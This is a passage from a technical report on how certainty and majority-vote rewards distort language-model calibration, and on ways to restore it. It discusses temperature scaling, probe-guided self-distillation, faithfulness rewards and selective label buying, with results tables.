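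| Coverage at 5% risk | Trained on mathematics: mathematics, other subjects | Trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.8%, 4.9% | 34.7%, 12.3% |
| Separate classifier | 33.6%, 1.5% | 14.2%, 6.0% |
| CARE | 42.4%, 15.9% | 74.7%, 23.6% |

The correctness-trained model was right on about 70% of the mathematics problems, but there was no confidence threshold at which 95% of its accepted answers were right. RLCR's result is more surprising, given its earlier calibration gains. Its model states only round values such as 0.8 or 0.9, so a large group of answers shares the highest value. If more than 5% of that group are wrong, coverage is zero, however well the lower values separate right answers from wrong ones.

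Their own method, Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation (CARE), pools 384 answers to different questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the threshold that allows the most coverage at a given risk. CARE rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, with a larger reward the further they are from it, and penalizes the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, a right answer receives a reward of 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.04 at 0.3. Two more rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values.

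Removing the extra reward that spreads confidence over the whole scale cut coverage on mathematics from 42.4% to 20.1%, and removing the one that favours confidence values few other answers share cut it to 30.2%. Removing the Brier score, the only term that rewards accurate probabilities, lowered coverage by just 2.1 points. So at a strict risk limit, coverage depends more on fine distinctions among the most confident answers than on whether the level of confidence is correct.

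Rodriguez and Rohrbach calculate coverage using the threshold that works best on the test answers. A deployed system would have to choose its threshold using other labelled answers and would probably do somewhat worse. The gain also depends on the model. On Gemma 4 E2B, which has 2.3 billion effective parameters, CARE covered only 0.7% of mathematics problems at 5% risk, but 37.7% at 10% risk.

None of the compared methods uses a certainty reward, but we can work out how useful agreement would be as a confidence signal for a model that majority voting has pushed to near-total agreement. Nearly all its answers would tie for the highest confidence, so coverage would be close to 100% if the model was wrong at most 5% of the time and close to zero otherwise.

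### Agents that act on their own confidence

An agent takes many steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, so a controller must decide along the way whether to continue, check the situation or hand over to a person. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained an agent in the live ALFWorld simulation. At each step, the agent stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Its expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward.

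Much of that, as with the early-step Brier score, came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%. This already helps a controller with a fixed threshold, which would have let the untrained agent continue many hopeless attempts. Ranking improved less. Among the most confident tenth of early steps, the share belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. When the controller used confidence to choose the more promising half of the tasks and attempted only those, the success rate was 36.2% with the untrained agent's confidence and between 34.9% and 36.2% with the trained agent's.

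The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same ALFWorld task. The training would therefore help a controller decide which tasks to hand over more than which of several attempts to keep. In a second environment, TextWorld, the agent did get better at judging early on whether an attempt was better than others at the same task. The paper also advises controllers to trust a band of high confidence rather than only the very highest values, which were overconfident.

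Another experiment in the same paper is more relevant to certainty rewards, although it didn't use one. The researchers trained the model on recorded attempts and rewarded it for reproducing the recorded action, using the right format and stating its confidence accurately. Before training, low token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Training cut the entropy to about a sixth of its earlier level, and low entropy became a sign of failure in two of them, with an AUROC of 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In those two environments, a controller that trusted the most certain steps would have done worse than one that chose at random.

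This result suggests that a large rise in token-level confidence can reverse an initially useful ranking. It isn't a direct test of how well the trained model's entropy predicts its own success, because the recorded attempts came from the untrained model. A reversed ranking would be worse than the ties in the earlier example, since a new threshold or more decimals wouldn't help.

### Confidence that feeds later training

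Developers can also use confidence to select training data. Suppose a developer builds a training set from a model's own answers, keeping only those with a confidence of at least 0.9. On the two-answer questions, the filter keeps none of the calibrated model's samples but 92% of the certainty-trained model's. All of the kept samples give the likelier answer, and 40% of them are wrong. The next model is then trained on only one answer to each question, and nothing in the data indicates that the other was nearly as plausible.

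When a model's confidence determines its next reward, majority voting stops training the model on a question once every response agrees, even if the shared answer is wrong, while self-certainty keeps changing the model. Zhao and colleagues expect that larger training runs will need to update the scorer periodically "to maintain calibration", but an updated scorer can inherit the model's overconfidence.

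Inflated confidence also makes it harder for a model to learn from correct answers that become available later. When a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.6, about 98% of groups of eight samples contain a different answer, which a correctness reward can reinforce if it is correct. At a probability of 0.92, the share falls to 49%, and at 0.9998 it falls to roughly one group in 600.

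### Questions without an answer

In many settings where labels are scarce, some questions have no correct answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence falls on such questions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get accurate judgments out of a model without labelled examples. Some of the methods in the study prompt the model with examples, including examples it has labelled itself, and others fit a linear probe to its internal activations. None of them trains the model by reinforcement learning on its certainty.

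The researchers mixed proposed solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be, and had each method score every statement for truth using Llama 3.1 70B. Ideally, right solutions would score high, wrong ones low, and political claims in the middle. They measured this as relative confidence,

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G is the set of scores on mathematics, P the set on politics, and the μ terms are their averages. The result is 1 if every political claim has the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

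Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but every method without labels for the task had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the average scores for the two subjects are equal, the political scores were spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematical ones, so the methods were nearly as confident about political values as about mathematics. Relative confidence can also be low because a method gives one subject higher scores overall, as one of the probes did. But a method that repeatedly prompted the model with its own true-or-false labels showed the overconfidence clearly, because it judged the mathematics well and was also confident about the politics.

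A probe trained with correct labels, and with a target of 0.5 for the political claims, did much better. The model's activations therefore contain enough information for a probe to treat the two kinds of statement differently, but the methods without labels didn't use it. Canavan and colleagues caution that the mixture is unrealistic because mathematics and politics are easy to tell apart, and that they didn't test every type of method.

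In principle, a certainty reward would have the same weakness. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three replies to an unanswerable question, training with β = 0.2 raises the first to 0.95. A correctness reward that counts every reply as wrong would produce no advantages and leave the probabilities unchanged. Canavan and colleagues worry that such failures will go unnoticed where there are no labels, because the error rate can't be measured without them. A user who suspects that a threshold of 0.9 has become too lenient would also have no labeled answers to help choose a better one.

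## Whether lost calibration can be restored

In the simplest case, training raised every probability to the same power, and taking the corresponding root restores calibration on every question. With β = 0.2, for example, training on a fixed certainty reward raised probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the sixth power, which gave 0.92 and 0.08 after rescaling. Taking the sixth roots of 0.92 and 0.08 and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives back 0.6 and 0.4. This does not reduce accuracy, because a user can sample answers from the trained model as before and take the root only when reading its confidence.

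### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) proposed this kind of correction for image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

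This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so T = 6 undoes the sharpening above. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the most likely option stays the same.

Guo and colleagues chose T using labelled examples that the network had not trained on, picking the value that gave the correct answers the highest average log-probability. This lowered ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer network that sorted images into a hundred classes. More flexible corrections were often worse. One that learned a matrix of weights raised the same network's ECE to 25.49%, because it had far too many parameters for the number of examples.

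The labels are necessary because a model's accuracy can't be determined from its outputs alone. Suppose two models both give their answers a confidence of 0.92, but the first is right 60% of the time and the second 92%. The first needs a temperature of 6 and the second a temperature of 1, even though their outputs are identical. Temperature is the only number to fit, so a small set of labels can correct most of the error. With a hundred labelled answers from the first model, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the corrected confidence would typically be off by about as much.

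### When one temperature is not enough

Training may sharpen a model's answers to some questions more than others. For example, when the reward averages log-probabilities over the response, the exponent depends on the response's length. Suppose half of a model's answers started at 0.60 and training raised them to 0.92, while the other half started at 0.92 and did not change. If the model was calibrated before training, the first half are right 60% of the time and the second half 92%. The best single temperature is about 2.1, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.76. The ECE is then zero because 76% of the answers are right, but the model is 16 points overconfident on the first half and 16 points underconfident on the second.

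Majority voting causes a different problem because, in the fixed-reward formula, its reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer (its probability divided by the probability of all the others) by exp(1/β) rather than raising probabilities to a power. With β = 0.5, an answer at 0.60 rises to 0.92 and one at 0.80 rises to 0.97. A temperature of about 5.9 returns the first to 0.60 but lowers the second to 0.64 instead of 0.80. Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues simplified, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. It can undo this change because multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the logit.

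A correction fitted to one subject can also fail on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single temperature can't correct errors that differ between domains, and that users must fit it again when the questions change. Xi and colleagues corrected Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA with isotonic regression, which can learn any rule that keeps the confidences in order. This lowered ECE from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other sets of factual questions, the same rule lowered average ECE only from 0.542 to 0.274. Accuracy was 73% on TriviaQA and 26% on the others, so a rule that matched the first accuracy was bound to overstate confidence on the second.

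*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that predicts a separate temperature for each token, because training on human preferences can distort calibration by different amounts. The method improved calibration by roughly 10% to 50% over earlier corrections on three benchmarks. It uses features of each token as well as its probability, so in principle it could adjust two answers differently even if both had a probability of 0.92. It still needs a dataset of example answers to learn from.

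#### Confidence that has reached 100%

If a model gives the same answer in all 64 samples, its agreement is 1. Any rescaling turns that 1 into the same number for every such question, so it can't separate questions the model usually gets right from those it often gets wrong. For the earlier mix of questions with accuracies of 60%, 80% and 95%, the best rescaling can do is assign every answer the average, 0.78.

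The logits may still contain the original differences in confidence. In the fixed-reward case with β = 0.05, sampling at a temperature of 21 would recover the original probabilities if the program stored the logits precisely enough. For a one-token answer, this would also restore disagreement among samples. For a long solution, the higher temperature would apply to every token and probably ruin the text.

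#### Reasoning that has already settled the answer

Rescaling can't help much if the probability measures something other than the answer's chance of being correct. In experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, the probability of the decision token, which names the chosen option, mostly measured how clearly the preceding text pointed to that option. A high temperature would spread these probabilities out without changing what they measure. On TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.636 for the answer tokens' average probability, against 0.825 for the model's stated confidence.

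Yaldiz and colleagues therefore trained the decision token with a separate loss and the rest of the response with GRPO as usual. The separate loss pushes the token's probability towards 1 when the answer is right and towards an even split among the options when it is wrong. ECE was 3 to 8.4 points lower than with ordinary GRPO in all twelve combinations of model and test set. Accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points.

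The target itself leaves some overconfidence. If a model can't tell which of its decisions are wrong, the loss is lowest when the chosen option has the average of the two targets,

p + (1 − p)/K

where p is the chance that the decision is right and K is the number of options. For a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" that is right 60% of the time, that is 0.80. The method also needs a correct answer for every training question, as does the supervised fine-tuning that repaired a reinforcement-trained Qwen model in an earlier comparison.

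### Teaching a model to state what a probe finds

A model's internal activations may contain better information about correctness than its probabilities or its words. In probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD), Xi and colleagues extract this information with a linear probe and then train the model to state the result.

1. The model reasons about each question, gives an answer and states a confidence from 1 to 100. Another model grades its answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions.
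2. The researchers fit the probe to predict these grades from the activations at the last token before the answer.
3. The model writes 20 responses to each training question, and the probe scores every response.
4. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever it appears in the reasoning. It leaves the answer as it was.
5. A further model discards responses whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.
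6. The researchers fine-tune a model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. Afterwards the probe is no longer necessary.

The table shows stated confidence for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns are averages over three sets of factual questions not used in training.

| Training | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
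| Probe-SD, starting from the reasoning model | 0.031 | 0.926 | 0.135 | 0.774 |
| Probe-SD, starting from the base model | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Base model, probe scores averaged per question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| Base model, measured accuracy per question | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |

Xi and colleagues' main version starts from the base model, before it was trained to reason. In the second row, they fine-tuned the overconfident model itself, which is closer to what repair usually means. Its ECE of 0.031 is nearly as good as the main version's, though accuracy on the other sets was 25.8%, against 27.9% with the base model. Replacing the confidence numbers in the training responses was essential. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on responses with their original confidence, ECE on the other sets stayed at 0.522.

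The last row is surprising. The share of a question's 20 responses that were right is a more accurate estimate than the probe's score, yet it produced a worse-calibrated model. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they come from the model's own activations. Measured accuracy also varies in ways the activations don't reflect. The model can only memorise that variation for each training question, which doesn't help with new questions.

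The method transferred well to other tasks, but unevenly. Training on one multiple-choice test, MMLU, lowered ECE on a harder one from 0.127 to 0.058. A probe fitted to TriviaQA still ranked answers usefully on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, but its probabilities were on the wrong scale. Getting accurate confidence in mathematics would therefore require some graded mathematics problems.

The probe mostly separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. It is worse at telling correct from incorrect responses to the same question, with an AUROC of only 0.650 on Qwen3-14B. It also misses consistent mistakes, giving an average confidence of 0.67 when the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options. Certainty rewards can produce such mistakes by training the model to always give a wrong answer that it previously gave most of the time. Xi and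 colleagues didn't test a model trained with these rewards, so it is unclear how much of the probe's signal would remain.

### Calibration without correct answers

If two models have identical outputs but different accuracies, like the two with a confidence of 0.92, a method without labels must get its information about accuracy from another source or assume it. Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2019) tried to fit the temperature of image classifiers without labels in *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling*, so the idea predates certainty rewards for language models.

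*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the model from before post-training as the reference. In the two-answer example, that would mean keeping the starting model and using its confidence of 0.6 instead of the trained model's 0.92. This works if the starting model was calibrated, but it can't improve on that model's calibration. The starting model's confidence may also not fit the trained model's answers if training has changed them or made them more accurate.

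#### Scoring confidence against the majority vote

Another possibility is to keep the RLCR reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* and replace the correct answer with the model's own majority answer. Let v be 1 if a response matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be its stated confidence. The reward is v − (q − v)². If the response matches the vote with probability m, the average reward is

m² − (q − m)²

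The best stated confidence is therefore q = m, the chance of matching the vote, regardless of whether the vote is right.

The table shows illustrative calculations of this for a question with two possible answers, where the more likely one is right 60% of the time. The calculations use groups of eight responses and break tied votes at random.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Best stated confidence in it | Best stated confidence in the other answer | Accuracy of the likelier answer |
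|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 0.92 | above 0.99 | 0.01 | 60% |

Even in the first row, where the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the reward trains it to state a confidence of 0.81, because the likelier answer wins the vote more often than it appears in a single sample. Training also makes the likelier answer more common, since with the best stated confidence it receives an average reward of 0.65 and the other answer only 0.19. This moves the model down the table until it states almost 100% confidence in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

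Comparing each response with one other random sample, instead of with the vote, removes the exaggeration. A response with the more likely answer then matches 60% of the time, and a response with the other answer matches 40% of the time, which are the correct confidences for a calibrated model. But the answers have to stay fixed during this training. If the training also rewards matching, the more likely answer still becomes more common, and the confidence target rises with it.

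### Confidence that matches the model's own consistency

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state how consistent its answers are. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, calls confidence faithful when it matches the model's internal uncertainty, which they estimate from agreement among samples. They distinguish this from factual calibration, in which confidence matches accuracy. The small Qwen model from the beginning of this report, which ended up answering 1 to nearly every problem, would be almost perfectly faithful if it stated 100% confidence, even though it was right only 2.4% of the time.

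In their method, RLMF, the model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its response. A sentence counts as faithful if that number is close enough to the agreement among samples. The model also predicts what share of its sentences are faithful, and the training program compares this prediction with the measured share:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − measured share)²

If a response is more faithful than the group average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. If 80% of the sentences in such a response are faithful, a prediction of 80% gives a multiplier of 2, and a prediction of 30% gives 1.75. Liu and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

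RLMF still needs labels because its reward also has terms for correct answers and factual calibration, as well as one for format. Liu and colleagues included the calibration term because training for faithfulness alone can make factual calibration worse. They trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten datasets. In the table, a faithfulness score of 1 is perfect. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same reward without the multiplier.

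| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF clearly made the models more faithful. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was large for Qwen and modest for Llama. The Brier scores are harder to interpret because they compare accuracy with the agreement among samples, not with the number the model states. They improved for both models, but ordinary reinforcement learning scored better on Llama. Because the reward includes correct answers, the experiment can't show how training for faithfulness alone would affect accuracy or factual calibration.

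A version with only the faithfulness term would need no labels. It could be useful if the model's samples still disagree more on questions it gets wrong, because a user could then see the level of disagreement from a single response. If majority-vote training has made the samples agree almost completely, a faithful confidence score would be close to 100% on every question, including those the model gets wrong.

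### Buying labels where the vote is likely to be wrong

If some correct answers are necessary, the practical question is how many are needed and for which problems. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train on majority votes but obtain the correct answers to selected problems. Their method, CARE (Correction-Aware Reliability Estimation), is unrelated to Rodriguez and Rohrbach's CARE, which trains stated confidence for selective answering.

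Their first experiment supports the idea. Training on majority votes improved Qwen3 models at first and then made them much worse, as in earlier studies. When the researchers removed the problems on which the vote was wrong, performance stayed stable, so the wrong votes were the main cause of the collapse.

Some wrong votes matter more than others. Wang, Lu and colleagues compute the advantages of all the responses to a problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with the vote, and call the distance between the two lists the Corrective Advantage Gap. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer. If the other three are right, the gap is 5.66, the largest possible, because the vote rewards the responses it should penalise and penalises the ones it should reward. If none of the eight is right, the gap is 2.83. Obtaining the correct answer then stops the wrong answer from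 being rewarded, but there is no right response to reinforce.

The gap depends on the correct answer, so the training program has to predict the gap before buying a label. It uses two small classifiers, whose inputs include the model's activations, the split of the vote and the lengths of the responses. The first estimates the probability that the vote is right. The program trains on the votes most likely to be right without buying labels for them, and gives less weight to those with lower estimated probabilities. For the remaining problems, the second classifier estimates how many outvoted responses are right, which determines the expected gap. The program buys labels for the problems with the largest expected gaps and discards the rest. It also trains the classifiers on each new label.

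The next table gives average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks. CARE and random selection both had correct answers for 20% of the training problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Votes only | Random 20% | CARE 20% | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.89 | 23.18 | 22.86 | 25.67 | 26.69 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.72 | 32.03 | 32.15 | 37.07 | 41.14 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.39 | 36.52 | 35.46 | 43.59 | 44.59 |

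With a fifth of the labels, CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between training on votes and training on correct answers. Labeling a random fifth of the problems barely helped, because the wrong votes on the other 80% were still in the training data. Training on only that random fifth worked better than training on it together with the votes. On the smallest model, CARE matched full supervision with 40% of the labels and exceeded it with 80%.

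Wang, Lu and colleagues report accuracy but no measure of calibration, such as ECE. CARE should reduce confident errors, since it reinforces fewer wrong answers. But rewarding correctness also pushes a model towards certainty, so the labels CARE obtains wouldn't by themselves keep the model's confidence accurate.

Reusing CARE's labels to fit a temperature would make the model underconfident on other problems unless the developer adjusted for how the labelled problems were chosen. CARE collects labels mainly where it predicts that the vote is wrong, so accuracy on those problems would be lower than usual. A separate random sample of a few hundred labelled problems would avoid this bias. If the model's answers still differ in confidence, that sample could correct its overall level of confidence, but the developer would need a new sample whenever the kind of problem changed.
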